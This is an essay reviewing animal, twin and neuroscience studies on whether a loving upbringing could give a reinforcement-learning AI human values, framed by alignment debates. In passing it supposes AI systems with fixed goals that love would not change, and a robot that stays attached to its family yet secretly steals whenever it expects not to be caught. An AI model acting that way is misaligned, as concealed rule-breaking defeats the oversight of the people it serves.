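Kochanska's work suggests that affection helps children adopt their parents' rules, but Byrnes expects that raising a machine in a loving family would fail unless programmers first built in something like human social instincts. He points out that people have raised wolves and chimpanzees from birth with love and firm but gentle limits, and that these stories often end with someone being maimed.

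Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose only goal is more paperclips. He argues that loving parents wouldn't change it, because nothing in it would respond to love as a child does. He also thinks, for the same reason as with the fur coat, that making an AI kind in all circumstances would be easier than making one that becomes kind only if its parents treat it well.

In the paperclip example, the AI's aim is already fixed, whereas the proposal is about a learner whose aims depend on its experience. Wolves and chimpanzees raised by humans are a better test, since they learn from reward and punishment. But they differ from children in strength, language and general intelligence, so if one of them doesn't acquire human values, a lack of human social instincts is only one possible reason.

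### Chimpanzees in the nursery

In 1931, the psychologist Winthrop Kellogg and his wife Luella began raising a seven-and-a-half-month-old chimpanzee called Gua alongside their ten-month-old son, Donald. The reasoning, according to Science News' *From the August 26, 1933, issue* (1933), was that if training and human company make people human, a young ape that gets the same treatment should become "humanized". No American zoo would lend the couple an infant ape, according to Time's *Science*, but the Yale ape expert Robert Yerkes did. For nine months the Kelloggs treated the two alike and, Smithsonian Magazine reports, spent twelve hours a day testing them on everything from reflexes to obedience.

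Gua did well at first. She learned to use a spoon before Donald did, obeyed more readily, and for some months responded correctly to more spoken phrases than he did. After a scolding she would offer a kiss, and she seemed relieved when somebody accepted it. She may have felt remorse, but chimpanzees also kiss each other after fights, and she might have kissed only to end the scolding.

Gua never began to speak, but Donald started to copy her. When she barked for an orange, he would usually "take up this imitative call", the Kelloggs wrote (quoted in GBH's *What Are the Planet's Real Talking Chimps and Gorillas Saying*, 2017). The Kelloggs may have ended the experiment because he was slow to learn language. Mind Matters' *Psychology* (2023) gives another possible reason, that Gua was getting stronger and they feared she would hurt Donald. She was about 16 months old when the experiment ended,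 so nobody found out what sort of adult this upbringing would have produced.

Nim Chimpsky's upbringing lasted longer. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, placed him with a large New York family in 1973, when he was about two weeks old, to see whether he could learn sign language. Nim learned around 125 signs. He also learned to get out of lessons by signing "dirty", which meant he needed the toilet, when he didn't need to go. He signed "sorry" after misbehaving, but he also bit his teachers, one of them badly in the face. He was still under four when the project ended.

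Nim's case is a poor test of the effects of growing up in a loving family, though. Terrace moved him out of his first home before he was two, and Nim had about 60 teachers, which would unsettle a human child too.

Byrnes's remark about injuries fits at least one case. In Connecticut in 2009, a chimpanzee called Travis attacked a friend of the owner who had raised him at home from infancy. The friend lost her hands and her sight. Nobody knows how typical Travis was, because home-raised chimpanzees that never attack anyone don't make the news. An adult chimpanzee is also much stronger than a person, and a toddler in a rage would be dangerous too with that strength.

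Experiments suggest that a human upbringing does change chimpanzees. In 1993, Michael Tomasello, Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and Ann Kruger tested how well chimpanzees copied actions such as using an unfamiliar tool. Three chimpanzees that people had raised and taught to communicate with symbols did about as well as toddlers, while three raised by their mothers did much worse.

Chimpanzees sometimes help people as well. When Warneken and Tomasello tested toddlers with dropped pegs and closed cabinets, they also tested three young human-raised chimpanzees. The chimpanzees often handed their caregiver something she was reaching for, without any reward, but seldom helped with harder problems like the cabinet. In later experiments, 36 chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary also handed a stick to a person they hardly knew, whether or not they were rewarded. But Joan Silk and colleagues found in 2005 that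 18 captive chimpanzees didn't give food to a neighbour, although they could have done so without getting less themselves.

So chimpanzees seem to have some social instincts, which may differ from ours or respond to different things, and a human home can build on them. An ordinary reinforcement learner would start with fewer of these instincts than Gua did.

### Wolf puppies and dog puppies

Wolves and dogs are closely related enough to interbreed, so comparing them is cleaner than comparing apes and children. In the early 2000s, researchers in Budapest gave 13 wolf pups and 11 dog puppies the same intensive care, with a human companion day and night for their first months. At four months, they tested the animals using a procedure that psychologists use with human infants, in which the caregiver and a stranger take turns leaving the room and coming back. The dogs clearly treated their caregiver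 differently from the stranger, for example by greeting her more eagerly, but the wolves mostly didn't.

In 2022, Christina Hansen Wheat and colleagues ran a similar test on 10 wolves and 12 dogs they had raised the same way, and got a different result. At 23 weeks, the wolves preferred the familiar person to the stranger as clearly as the dogs did. Some wolves paced nervously during the test, and they paced less when the familiar person was with them. Hansen Wheat had earlier found that three of 13 wolf pups fetched a ball for a stranger without being trained to. These studies use so few animals, usually from a handful of litters, that one unusually friendly litter could change the outcome.

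In 2021, Hannah Salomons, Brian Hare and colleagues ran a larger comparison of 44 dog puppies and 37 wolf pups, and gave the wolves more human contact. People fed the wolf pups by hand and slept beside them from soon after birth, while most of the dog puppies lived with their mothers and littermates. The researchers then hid food under one of two bowls and pointed to it. Of the 31 dog puppies that completed the training for this task, 17 reliably chose the right bowl, compared with none of the 26 wolf pups. The dogs were also about 30 times as likely to approach a stranger. The two species did about equally well on memory tests that didn't involve people.

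This is strong evidence that more human company can't always make up for a difference in what an animal is born with. It is weaker evidence about values, because following a pointing finger is a way of finding food. But an animal that readily approaches people and attends to what they do will learn far more from them.

It is also hard to give two species the same upbringing. Harry and Martha Frank compared wolf pups with malamute puppies from 6 to 25 weeks of age, as Feuerbacher and Wynne describe in *A History of Dogs as Subjects in North American Experimental Psychological Research*. The malamutes generally did better when people trained them, and the wolves did better on problems they had to work out themselves. But the wolf pups had been much more active in their first six weeks, so they may have had more practice at solving problems. The Franks also noted that basenjis, another dog breed,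 had done about as well as wolves on such problems in earlier work.

For *Genetics and the Social Behaviour of the Dog*, Scott and Fuller raised puppies of five breeds on the principles of a well-run school. Heredity affected almost every trait they tested. The breeds differed widely in emotion and motivation, but none was clearly better at solving problems. If breeding mostly changes what a dog fears and wants, evolution could alter an animal's response to people without changing how it learns.

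A Russian experiment supports the same conclusion. From 1959, Dmitri Belyaev and Lyudmila Trut bred silver foxes on a farm in Siberia, choosing as parents only the foxes least hostile to people. Within a few decades, most of the pups wagged their tails and licked their keepers. The researchers also bred a line for aggression. When they gave newborn pups from one line to mothers from the other, the pups still grew up to behave much like their biological parents.

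Upbringing can partly work around an inherited temperament. Feuerbacher and Wynne also describe a line of pointers that researchers in Arkansas bred to be nervous. From two months old, these dogs tended to freeze at loud noises and avoid people. They still pointed at the scent of quail, and the researchers used this to train five of them to hunt, with a quail wing as the reward. The training included bringing birds back to a person. On film the dogs looked normal, but they still behaved nervously in the standard tests. Someone who saw them only in the field would have thought the training had cured them, and a family judging its robot only at home could make the same mistake.

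### Dogs and forbidden food

In 1968, Richard Solomon, Lucille Turner and Michael Lessac reported an experiment on dogs that closely resembles Alexander's cookie theft. They offered puppies a choice between meat, which the puppies loved, and dry food. When a puppy went for the meat, the experimenter hit the puppy with a rolled-up newspaper. Some puppies were hit immediately, some after 5 seconds of eating, and some after 15. All of them learned to eat the dry food and leave the meat alone.

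The experimenter then left each hungry puppy alone in daily sessions with a large bowl of meat and a very small helping of dry food. Puppies that had been punished after a 15-second delay held out for about three minutes on average before eating the meat. Those punished after 5 seconds held out for about eight days, and those punished immediately held out for about two weeks.

| Delay before the blow | Average time before eating the meat when alone |
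|---|---|
| None | About two weeks |
| 5 seconds | About eight days |
| 15 seconds | About three minutes |

All three groups had obeyed while the experimenter was present, so no one could have predicted from their obedience how differently they would behave alone. The result agrees with what Aronfreed found after varying when boys were told "No".

Solomon (1964), in *Punishment*, had already mentioned puppies that would starve to death rather than eat forbidden horsemeat, although he called these observations preliminary. He thought punishment works so well here because the animal has another way to get what it wants. In an experiment he cites, rats took one route to food until researchers began punishing them for using it. Once they had a new route, they never took the old one again. By the same logic, a child who can always ask for a biscuit has little reason to find out whether stealing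 one is still punished.

The puppies that held out for two weeks behaved like Alexander's boy, who has stopped testing his rule. Since they never tasted the meat, they never learned that it was safe. Social instincts may have had nothing to do with it. Solomon also describes cats that starved themselves after receiving electric shocks while eating, though nobody had shown disapproval. When the shock came before the food, as a signal that it was available, the cats began eating within five seconds. Fear can therefore produce lasting avoidance without any idea of wrongdoing, and the puppies may have been afraid of the meat itself.

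Pet dogs obey much less when nobody is watching them. In a 2003 experiment by Josep Call and colleagues, a person forbade dogs to take a piece of food. The dogs took more food when she turned her back, closed her eyes or played a computer game than when she watched them, and they took the most when she left. Juliane Kaminski and colleagues reported in 2013 that dogs were also more likely to steal food in the dark. Their behavior depended on whether the food was lit, not whether the person was, so the dogs may have had some idea of what she could see.

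These dogs seem to have learned only to avoid being caught, whereas Solomon's puppies seem to have learned a stricter rule, at least for a while. One likely reason is that his puppies were hit whenever they touched the meat, while ordinary owners miss many thefts. Byrnes's argument about unpunished violations predicts this contrast. But a pet dog might also take "no" from a stranger to mean "not while I'm here", in which case it isn't disobeying if it takes the food after she leaves.

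A person's presence may also explain some of dogs' apparent self-control. In one experiment, dogs held a modest treat in their mouths for up to 18 minutes to swap it for a better one. *Reward type and behavioural patterns predict dogs' success* suggests that they may have waited because the experimenter, who in two cases was the dog's owner, was facing them. This possibility makes it harder to interpret *Dogs wait longer for better rewards than wolves*, in which dogs did better than wolves at every delay.

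The online story about a dog that was miserable about breaking its absent owner's rule is shaky evidence that dogs internalise rules better than cats. Many owners are sure that their dogs feel guilty, but the psychologist Alexandra Horowitz found in 2009 that dogs looked guilty mainly when their owners scolded them, including when they had done nothing wrong. In *Are owners' reports of their dogs' 'guilty look' influenced*, owners forbade their dogs to eat a piece of food and then left. By the time they came back, either the dog had eaten the food or the experimenter had removed it, and owners couldn't tell which from the way the dog greeted them.

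### What heritability measures

Psychologists compare identical and fraternal twins to separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing. Identical twins share essentially all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins resemble each other more in kindness than fraternal twins do, genes probably explain the difference, as long as parents don't treat identical twins more alike in ways that affect kindness.

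*Heritability* ($h^2$) is the proportion of the differences between people in a particular population that genetic differences account for. *Shared environment* ($c^2$) is the proportion due to whatever makes children in the same family alike, such as a strict household or a poor neighbourhood. In the simplest model, the correlations between twins are

$$r_{\text{identical}} = h^2 + c^2, \qquad r_{\text{fraternal}} = \tfrac{1}{2}h^2 + c^2$$

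Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$h^2 = 2\,(r_{\text{identical}} - r_{\text{fraternal}})$$

If the correlation is 0.64 for identical twins and 0.335 for fraternal twins, then $h^2$ is 0.61 and $c^2$ is 0.03. Ariel Knafo and Robert Plomin reported these values of $h^2$ and $c^2$ in 2006 for helpful and considerate behaviour at age seven, using parents' ratings of more than 9,000 pairs of British twins.

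| Source of the differences between children | Age 2 | Age 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Genes (heritability) | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Shared environment | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Everything else, including errors in measurement | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Families seem to matter a great deal at age two and hardly at all at seven. Part of this change may come from the ratings, because the same parent rates both twins, and a parent who rates all toddlers generously will make them look alike. But Knafo and colleagues found a similar change in 2008 when researchers watched how toddlers reacted to someone who seemed hurt. Shared environment explained most of the differences in empathy at 14 months and none at three years. Adults' behaviour in experiments with money appears less heritable. A 2008 study measured how much money Swedish and American twins entrusted to a stranger and how much they returned, and genes explained only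 10–20% of the differences.

None of these numbers measures how much of kindness is innate. If a hundred families each bought a copy of the same robot, and some of the robots became more helpful than others, the heritability of helpfulness among them would be zero because they all run the same program. Yet that program may be the only reason they help anybody. Likewise, humans have two eyes because of their genes, but most differences in how many eyes people have come from accidents and disease.

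The same point applies to guilt in the cookie model. If the genome gives every child a guilt of 1.0 for stealing, and different families add between 0 and 0.4, the heritability of guilt is zero, although most of the guilt is innate. If instead no child starts with any guilt and all parents scold equally, but genes make some children learn faster from scolding, the heritability is 100%, although nobody would feel guilty without the scolding.

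Parents may affect their children even when the estimate for shared environment is low. The estimate leaves out the effects of what nearly all parents do, and of whatever affects two siblings differently, such as a father being patient with one child and harsh with the other. It also barely reflects the effects of extreme neglect, which is rare among families in twin studies and even rarer among adoptive families.

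In his 2022 essay *The heritability of human values*, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued against shard theory, the idea that people build up their values from experience, starting from a few simple rewards. He argued that genes affect people's politics, religiousness and other values, and that for many traits their influence grows with age. He would expect genes to matter less if shard theory were right.

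Defenders of shard theory can reply that the simple rewards vary with people's genes. A man whose genes make him find loud strangers slightly more unpleasant will have different experiences for 40 years, and may end up with different politics. Twin studies suggest that genes account for perhaps a third to a half of the differences in adults' political attitudes, including attitudes to taxes that didn't exist when our ancestors were evolving. Evolution can't have supplied opinions about those taxes directly, so genes must affect them through learning. Miller's evidence is therefore compatible with shard theory, but it counts against the view that the learner's starting point hardly matters.

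### Children with little guilt

Some children feel unusually little guilt or empathy and don't seem to care how they do at school or whether people are upset with them. Psychologists call these *callous-unemotional traits*. Children with these traits are more likely than others to develop psychopathy as adults, a lasting pattern of callousness, manipulation and antisocial behaviour, though most don't. Among children raised in ordinary homes, these children are the closest to a learner without some of the usual social instincts.

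In 2005, Essi Viding and colleagues used teachers' ratings of about 3,700 pairs of seven-year-old British twins to compare the most callous children with the rest. They attributed 67% of the gap between the two groups to genes and none of it to shared environment. They also compared children who had serious behaviour problems with other children. Genes explained 81% of that gap when the children with behaviour problems were also callous, but only 30% when they weren't. So two children may steal and hit others for different reasons, and upbringing seems to contribute more when the child isn't callous.

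In 2016, Luke Hyde and colleagues tested whether warm parenting can offset an inherited risk of callousness. They studied 561 adopted children, most of whom had little or no contact with their biological mothers. Children whose biological mothers had a history of serious antisocial behaviour tended to be more callous at 27 months, but this link was weak or absent when their adoptive mothers had often responded to them with praise and affection.

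The zero for shared environment in Viding's study doesn't rule out effects from parents treating twins differently. In 2018, Rebecca Waller and colleagues found that, within pairs of identical twins, the twin whose parents treated them more harshly or with less warmth tended to be more callous. Genes can't explain this difference, because identical twins share them, but a parent might also become harsher with a twin who was already more difficult.

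Rachael Bedford and colleagues reported in 2015 that babies who at five weeks old followed a moving face less than a moving red ball tended to have more callous-unemotional traits at two and a half. The association was modest, but consistent with the idea that a weak interest in faces leaves a child with less experience of other people's feelings.

Punishment doesn't work very well on these children. David Hawes and Mark Dadds taught the parents of 56 badly behaved boys, aged four to eight, to reward good behaviour and use time-outs for bad behaviour. The callous boys were less bothered by time-outs and improved less when their parents began using them, but they responded to rewards about as well as the other boys. Adults with psychopathy also tend to learn poorly from punishment in laboratory tasks, especially when they are concentrating on winning something. Alexander's sociopath learns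 "don't get caught stealing", but many real sociopaths don't learn even that very well, which is partly why so many of them are in prison.

People with psychopathy usually know right from wrong. In 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues asked 109 prisoners which of eight acts would be wrong even if no rule or law forbade them. Prisoners with high psychopathy scores did about as well as the others. This supports Byrnes's distinction between learning facts and acquiring desires better than the line he quotes from *The Psychopath Test* does. But if people with psychopathy have a more general problem learning from punishment, as Millidge suspects, they aren't a clear example of an otherwise normal learner without social instincts.

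### Children without a family

When Romania's communist government fell in 1989, more than 100,000 children were living in state institutions. In many of these, a few carers looked after large numbers of babies, who spent most of the day in their cots. These children were born with ordinary human instincts, so their development is evidence of what those instincts produce without an ordinary upbringing.

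Researchers followed 165 Romanian children adopted by British families, and 52 children adopted within Britain, into their early twenties. The Romanian children who had spent less than six months in an institution turned out about as well as the British ones. Those who had spent longer there were much more likely to have lasting difficulties, including inattention and trouble getting on with people, even after 20 years in a good home. But about one in five of this group had no such problems at any age tested.

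The children had also been hungry and often ill, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the lack of affection. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project gives better evidence because it assigned children at random. Beginning in 2000, Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah selected 136 children between six months and two and a half years old who were living in institutions. They placed half of them with foster families they had recruited and trained, and left the others to whatever care the state provided. At three and a half, 49% of the foster children had a secure attachment to their main carer, compared with 18% of the other group and 65% of local children who had always lived with their families.

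When the children were four and a half, a stranger came to the door and invited them to go off with him. Almost none of the children who had always lived at home went, compared with about a quarter of the foster children and nearly half of the state-care group. The children from institutions were interested in people but hadn't developed the usual preference for the ones who looked after them.

Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues measured callous-unemotional traits when the children were about 12. Children who had lived in institutions had more of these traits than children who hadn't. Among the boys, those the project had placed with foster families were less callous than those it had left in state care, seemingly because their carers had responded more when they were upset. The girls showed no such difference. A result that holds for only one sex in a sample this small could easily be a fluke,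 but because the project assigned the children at random, it is some of the best evidence that upbringing affects how callous a child becomes.

Isolation harms puppies in a similar way. Feuerbacher and Wynne describe experiments in which Donald Hebb's group at McGill University raised puppies with almost no human contact until they were seven and a half months old. Some lived in closed cages they couldn't see out of. The puppies froze when they met people or anything new, interacted less with other dogs, and still behaved abnormally long after moving to normal housing. Some could hardly learn to avoid an electric shock, so the isolation had damaged more than their social behavior.

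The evidence from orphans and isolated puppies fits two accounts of social instincts. The instincts may be innate but need a caregiver to develop, as a gosling needs something to follow. Or children may learn to care about people largely because people care for them, and the children in institutions had too little to learn from. The second account has more trouble explaining why years in a good home didn't make up for what the children had missed. But a learner could get stuck early, and then better circumstances later wouldn't help much.

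Byrnes thinks of childhood mainly in terms of continuous learning, but he mentions the Romanian orphans as a reason not to ignore it. In 2017, David Jilk and colleagues proposed that researchers work out how human social instincts operate, build them into an AI, and only then raise it in a loving family. Byrnes guesses that a loving family would probably be good enough for such an AI, though he doubts it would be necessary. If the instincts were human-like, a poor upbringing would be a serious risk, because the AI would have the same needs that the Romanian institutions failed to meet.

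### Early damage to the front of the brain

In 1999, Steven Anderson, Antonio Damasio and colleagues described two young adults whose prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, had been damaged when they were babies. One, a woman of 20, was run over by a car at 15 months. The other, a man of 23, had an operation for a brain tumour at three months. Both seemed to recover well and had normal intelligence as adults. They had grown up in stable, middle-class homes with college-educated parents, and their brothers and sisters turned out normally.

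When the girl was about three, her parents began to notice that she hardly reacted to punishment. As a teenager she stole from her family and from other children, lied constantly and ended up in a series of treatment centres. She had a baby at 18 and neglected it. The man also stole and lied, usually so clumsily that people soon found him out, and he did nothing to support his child. Neither seemed to feel guilty.

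Adults who suffer similar injuries often make terrible decisions too, but unlike these two, they can still explain what is right and why. When researchers gave the two moral dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife's life, they reasoned like young children and mostly talked about how to avoid punishment. If an upbringing can fail almost entirely in this way, then punishment and explanation must depend on something in the brain that the injury destroyed.

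It is less clear what that something was. In a card game in which some decks win a lot but lose even more over time, both patients kept choosing the bad decks. Healthy players begin to sweat slightly before they reach for a bad deck, but these two didn't. The game involves no victims or disapproval, so the damage may have stopped them from using past punishment of any kind to judge a plan, rather than removing a concern for other people. In reinforcement learning terms, that would be a fault in the value function rather than the reward. An AI with a working value function but no social rewards wouldn't have the same problem.

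Two patients are also a very small sample, and researchers may have noticed them because they behaved so badly. But Spafford Ackerly and Arthur Benton described a similar case in 1948, a man whose frontal lobes had been severely abnormal since infancy. He had beautiful manners but kept stealing, and nothing his parents or teachers tried made any difference. Paul Eslinger and colleagues reviewed ten cases in 2004. Most of the patients had serious and lasting social problems, but these varied greatly with where and when the damage occurred.

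Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues made a more systematic comparison in 2014. They gave moral dilemmas to patients whose lower middle prefrontal cortex had been injured in childhood, and to others who had the injury as adults. Those injured in childhood were more willing to approve of breaking a moral rule for selfish reasons, such as lying on a tax return to save money. This group was again small, with fewer than ten patients, but the result supports the idea that this part of the brain helps people *acquire* moral values, and that people who lose it as adults can still draw on some of what they learned as children.

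## Brain circuits for care and social contact

In Byrnes's account, the brain region that those patients lost is part of the system that learns, and the drives that determine what it learns are deeper in the brain. If he is right, social instincts are circuits in particular places, and experimenters should be able to switch them on and off, as they have started to do in rodents.

### Learning and steering

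Byrnes's *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (revised 2026) assigns more than 90% of the human brain to a "learning subsystem", made up mainly of the cortex, the cerebellum and the striatum (a group of structures beneath the cortex that helps to select actions). Byrnes thinks that these parts at first produce random signals and become useful to the animal only as they learn. The genome still supplies the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and the speed at which each region learns.

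The rest is the "steering subsystem". Its main parts are the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that regulates things like hunger and body temperature, and the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord. The steering subsystem works from birth, holds the instincts of the species, and sends rewards to the learning subsystem. In *Two subsystems*, the next post in the series, Byrnes suggests that squirrels and people have roughly similar learning machinery, but a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts, while a person's brainstem rewards high social status. He admits this is oversimplified.

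An innate reaction needs a trigger that the genome can specify. A mouse runs when a dark shape expands overhead because a detector in its brainstem connects directly to a circuit for running away. The mouse's visual cortex may also learn to recognise diving birds, but the genome can't specify which neurons will do this. This is the difficulty Turner raised, and Byrnes thinks it is why mammals process vision twice, once in the cortex and once in a brainstem structure called the superior colliculus.

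This does not yet explain guilt, because the steering subsystem has no concept of a toy car or its owner. Byrnes proposes, as an essay in the magazine Asterisk explains, that the learning subsystem contains "thought assessors", circuits that learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. Laughter is the best-developed example. A baby laughs at tickling because an innate circuit detects slight danger in an otherwise safe situation. A thought assessor learns which other situations lead to laughter, so years later an awkward remark at dinner can make the same person laugh.

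A girl could acquire guilt in the same way. Seeing a classmate cry would trigger an innate reaction, and a thought assessor would learn to trigger the same reaction when the girl thinks of taking the classmate's car. This account depends on Byrnes's suggestion that such learning pauses when nobody else is there, because otherwise the guilt would fade.

### What neuroscientists accept and dispute

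Neuroscientists broadly accept that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain innate circuits for eating, fighting and mating. These older structures may also control most of what newborns do. Byrnes cites a 2023 review for the claim that the cortex doesn't control a newborn's eyes, face or limbs, and takes over only gradually during the first year and beyond. According to the essay in Asterisk, a 2023 survey of the mouse brain found a disproportionate number of its distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if most of the brain's evolved, species-specific detail were there, but the finding doesn't show that the cortex starts with none.

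Researchers disagree about the starting state of the cortex. Byrnes lists most evolutionary psychologists as opponents, including Cosmides and Tooby, who argue that humans evolved a cheat detector. Other researchers compare evolution to the first stage of training a language model, which would mean that a baby's cortex already contains some knowledge. Byrnes says it is hard to tell how many neuroscientists agree with him, because few of them ask the question in this form. He is confident mainly because he has assumed the division for years and found that it led to satisfying explanations, but a flexible enough theory can lead to satisfying explanations even if it is wrong. The essay is sympathetic to him but calls his theory "far from validated in its details".

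Experiments with monkeys support parts of both positions. In 2017, Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues described three monkeys that had grown up without seeing a face, because their caretakers wore welding masks. The monkeys didn't develop the patches of cortex that normally respond to faces, so the cortex seems to learn about faces from experience. But Arcaro and Livingstone found that newborn monkeys already have an orderly map of the visual field in their cortex. Activity before birth could have trained this map, so it doesn't refute Byrnes. The monkeys raised without faces also didn't look at faces more than at other things, which is harder to reconcile with his view that the brainstem draws a newborn's attention to faces.

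For the question about stealing, whether a social instinct exists matters more than where it is in the brain. If innate concern for others turned out to be in the cortex, Byrnes would be wrong about the anatomy, but an ordinary reinforcement learner would still lack that concern.

### Switching parental care on and off

In optogenetics, researchers alter chosen neurons so that they respond to light, then turn them on or off with light from an optical fibre in the brain. This lets them test whether the neurons cause a behaviour or are merely active during it.

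Zheng Wu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues at Harvard studied parental care in mice in 2014. Male laboratory mice usually attack pups if they have never mated, but they begin to look after pups about three weeks after mating, when their own would be due. The team studied neurons at the front of the hypothalamus that produce a signalling molecule called galanin. When they destroyed many of these neurons, both males and females cared for pups much less. Males that had been attacking pups stopped and groomed them instead when the researchers switched the neurons on.

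In 2018, Johannes Kohl, Dulac and colleagues found that different branches of this circuit have different functions. Stimulating one branch made mice groom pups more. Stimulating another, which runs to the brain's reward system, made them more willing to climb over a barrier to reach pups, but didn't make them groom more. In 2021, Anita Autry, Dulac and colleagues described nearby neurons with the opposite effect. Silencing these neurons made males attack pups less, and activating them made females neglect pups.

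When a male's galanin neurons are active, his behaviour changes at once, so he doesn't need to learn that grooming pups is rewarding. This is strong evidence that the hypothalamus contains a switch for care, and the branch to the reward system could also train the rest of the brain to find new ways of caring. But the switch is specifically for care of pups, and it depends on the animal's circumstances, since the same male may kill pups one month and look after them the next.

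### A need for company

Dulac's laboratory has also studied what makes mice seek each other out. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) separated adult female mice from their sisters for up to five days and then reunited them. The longer a mouse had been alone, the more time she spent with her sister afterwards. An hour together satisfied the need that had built up over five days. All six strains tested showed this rebound, but some much more strongly than others, so a mouse's genes affect how much she minds being alone.

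The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, quotes Dulac as saying that the brain keeps "some type of 'counter'" for each need. The counter for hunger is two opposing groups of neurons in the hypothalamus, one that responds to deprivation and one that responds to food. Liu and colleagues found a similar pair of groups for social contact. One group was active while a mouse was alone and stopped firing when she met her sister, and the other did the reverse. Most neurons in the second group are inhibitory, and some connect directly to the first group.

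The researchers then used light to control each group.

| Neurons | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Active when alone | Switched on in mice that already had company | Mice sought more contact, and avoided the place where this happened |
| Active when alone | Switched off in isolated mice | Mice sought less contact when reunited |
| Active when reunited | Switched on in isolated mice | Mice sought less contact, and preferred the place where this happened |
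| Active when reunited | Switched off during a reunion | No increase in contact |

The last result doesn't fit the simplest version of the theory. Liu and colleagues suggest that they may have reached too few of the neurons, or that the brain has other ways of detecting that the animal has had enough company.

The circuit depends largely on touch. Mice that could hear and smell their sisters through a perforated divider sought as much contact afterwards as mice that had been completely alone. Running 30 times through a tunnel lined with soft cloth reduced an isolated mouse's need for company, while a bare tunnel didn't. In a smaller test, soft cloth reduced activity in more than 90% of the 15 "alone" neurons recorded. These mice were from an unusually sociable strain, and mice of a less sociable strain showed no preference for the cloth.

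This is the kind of social instinct that Byrnes's theory needs, with a simple trigger that the genome can specify. The reward seems to work like the one Yoshida and Man gave their agents, which came from reducing a need. But they made half of the partner's need count as the agent's own, whereas a lonely mouse is relieving only her own loneliness. A piece of cloth can partly relieve it, just as a zoologist could stand in for a gosling's mother.

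A need for company would still make an upbringing more effective, because a child who needs her parents has more to lose when they are angry. In the cookie model, though, this only increases the punishment, which doesn't deter a theft nobody can discover. So a robot with only this drive might become very attached to its family and keep stealing from them whenever it thought it wouldn't be caught. The NOMIS Foundation's *Neural Circuits of Social and Physiological Needs* (2025), the abstract of a review by Dulac, reports increasing evidence for a need for company in humans too.

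### Comforting and reviving

Prairie voles, small North American rodents that form lasting pairs, come closer to caring about another animal's state. In 2016, James Burkett, Larry Young and colleagues removed one vole from a pair and gave it mild electric shocks. When it came back, its partner, which hadn't seen the shocks, groomed it sooner and for longer than after a separation without shocks. Voles did this for mates and familiar relatives but not for strangers. Meadow voles, a related but much less sociable species, didn't do it.

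The comforting stopped when the researchers blocked receptors for oxytocin, a hormone from the hypothalamus, in the anterior cingulate cortex. This fits Byrnes's picture of a steering signal that acts on the learning subsystem. But oxytocin may not be essential to social bonds in general. In 2023, Kristen Berendzen, Devanand Manoli and colleagues bred prairie voles without a working oxytocin receptor, and they still formed pairs and raised pups.

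Two teams reported in February 2025 that mice tend unconscious companions. Wenjian Sun, Li Zhang and colleagues at the University of Southern California put a mouse in with an anaesthetised partner. The mouse sniffed and groomed its partner, and if the partner still didn't respond, the mouse often bit its mouth and pulled its tongue. Pulling the tongue opened the partner's airway, and partners treated this way recovered sooner. Mice did this more for familiar partners and stopped once the partner began to move. They did it much less when the researchers interfered with oxytocin.

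Fangmiao Sun, Weizhe Hong and colleagues at UCLA saw similar grooming and traced it to the medial amygdala, which also responds to social smells. Mice treated an unconscious companion differently from one that was awake but stressed. Byrnes counts the amygdala as part of the learning subsystem, so his account implies that either the mice had learned some of this behavior or a signal from elsewhere was driving it.

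Laboratory mice have little chance to learn how to help an unresponsive companion, so an innate tendency is a reasonable explanation. But the behaviour could help the partner without the mouse intending it to. A mouse might find an unresponsive companion strange and keep trying stronger actions until something happens. *O Sister, Where Art Thou?*, a review of rescue behaviour in ants, describes how ants dig and bite at whatever is trapping another member of their colony. Few people would say that ants feel concern for each other, so evolution can probably produce effective rescue behaviour without it, even in an animal with a tiny brain.

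Early company also seems to affect whether mice help. In *Adolescent Social Isolation Induces Persistent Impairments in Emotional Discrimination and Helping Behavior* (2026), researchers kept some mice alone from weaning at three weeks until adulthood. These mice sniffed a stressed companion as much as other mice did, but only the other mice groomed a stressed companion more than a calm one. *Experience-dependent modulation of prosocial touch in mice* (2026) notes that animals may also help more after others have helped them. As with the children in Romanian institutions, an instinct may need company to develop.

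### Rats that free trapped companions

In 2011, Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason at the University of Chicago reported the best-known experiment on helping in rodents (annotated in Science in the Classroom's *Rats to the rescue!*). They shut a rat in a narrow plastic tube in the middle of an arena and let its cagemate loose outside. Only the free rat could open the tube's door, by tipping it over. The free rats learned to do this in about a week, without training.

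By the end of 12 daily sessions, 23 of 30 rats were regularly opening the door of a tube to free a trapped cagemate. Only 5 of 40 regularly opened it in the control conditions, when the tube was empty or held a toy rat. All six females learned to free their cagemate, compared with 17 of 24 males.

The researchers also gave rats a second tube containing five chocolate chips. The free rats opened both tubes about equally quickly, and in roughly half the sessions they left some chocolate for the other rat. They ate 3.5 chips on average, while rats without a companion ate nearly all five. A free rat could have eaten all the chocolate before freeing the other rat, so many rats gave up something they liked. They may not have been choosing to share, because a rat might also eat less when something else has its attention.

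### Who the rats help

The same group later tested whether rats are born ready to help their own kind (Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues, 2014, *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*). They used two strains, one white and the other black and white, and the free rat was always a white male. They counted a rat as an "opener" if it opened the door on at least two days in a row and three times in all.

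| The free white rat's experience | Trapped rat | Openers |
|---|---|---|
| Lives with a white rat | That cagemate | 6 of 8 |
| Lives with a white rat | White stranger | 10 of 12 |
| Lives with a black-and-white rat | That cagemate | 5 of 7 |
| Has never met a black-and-white rat | Black-and-white stranger | 4 of 16 |
| Once lived for two weeks with a black-and-white rat | Black-and-white stranger | 8 of 12 |
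| Grew up among black-and-white rats | White stranger | 1 of 8 |
| Grew up among black-and-white rats | Black-and-white stranger | 5 of 8 |

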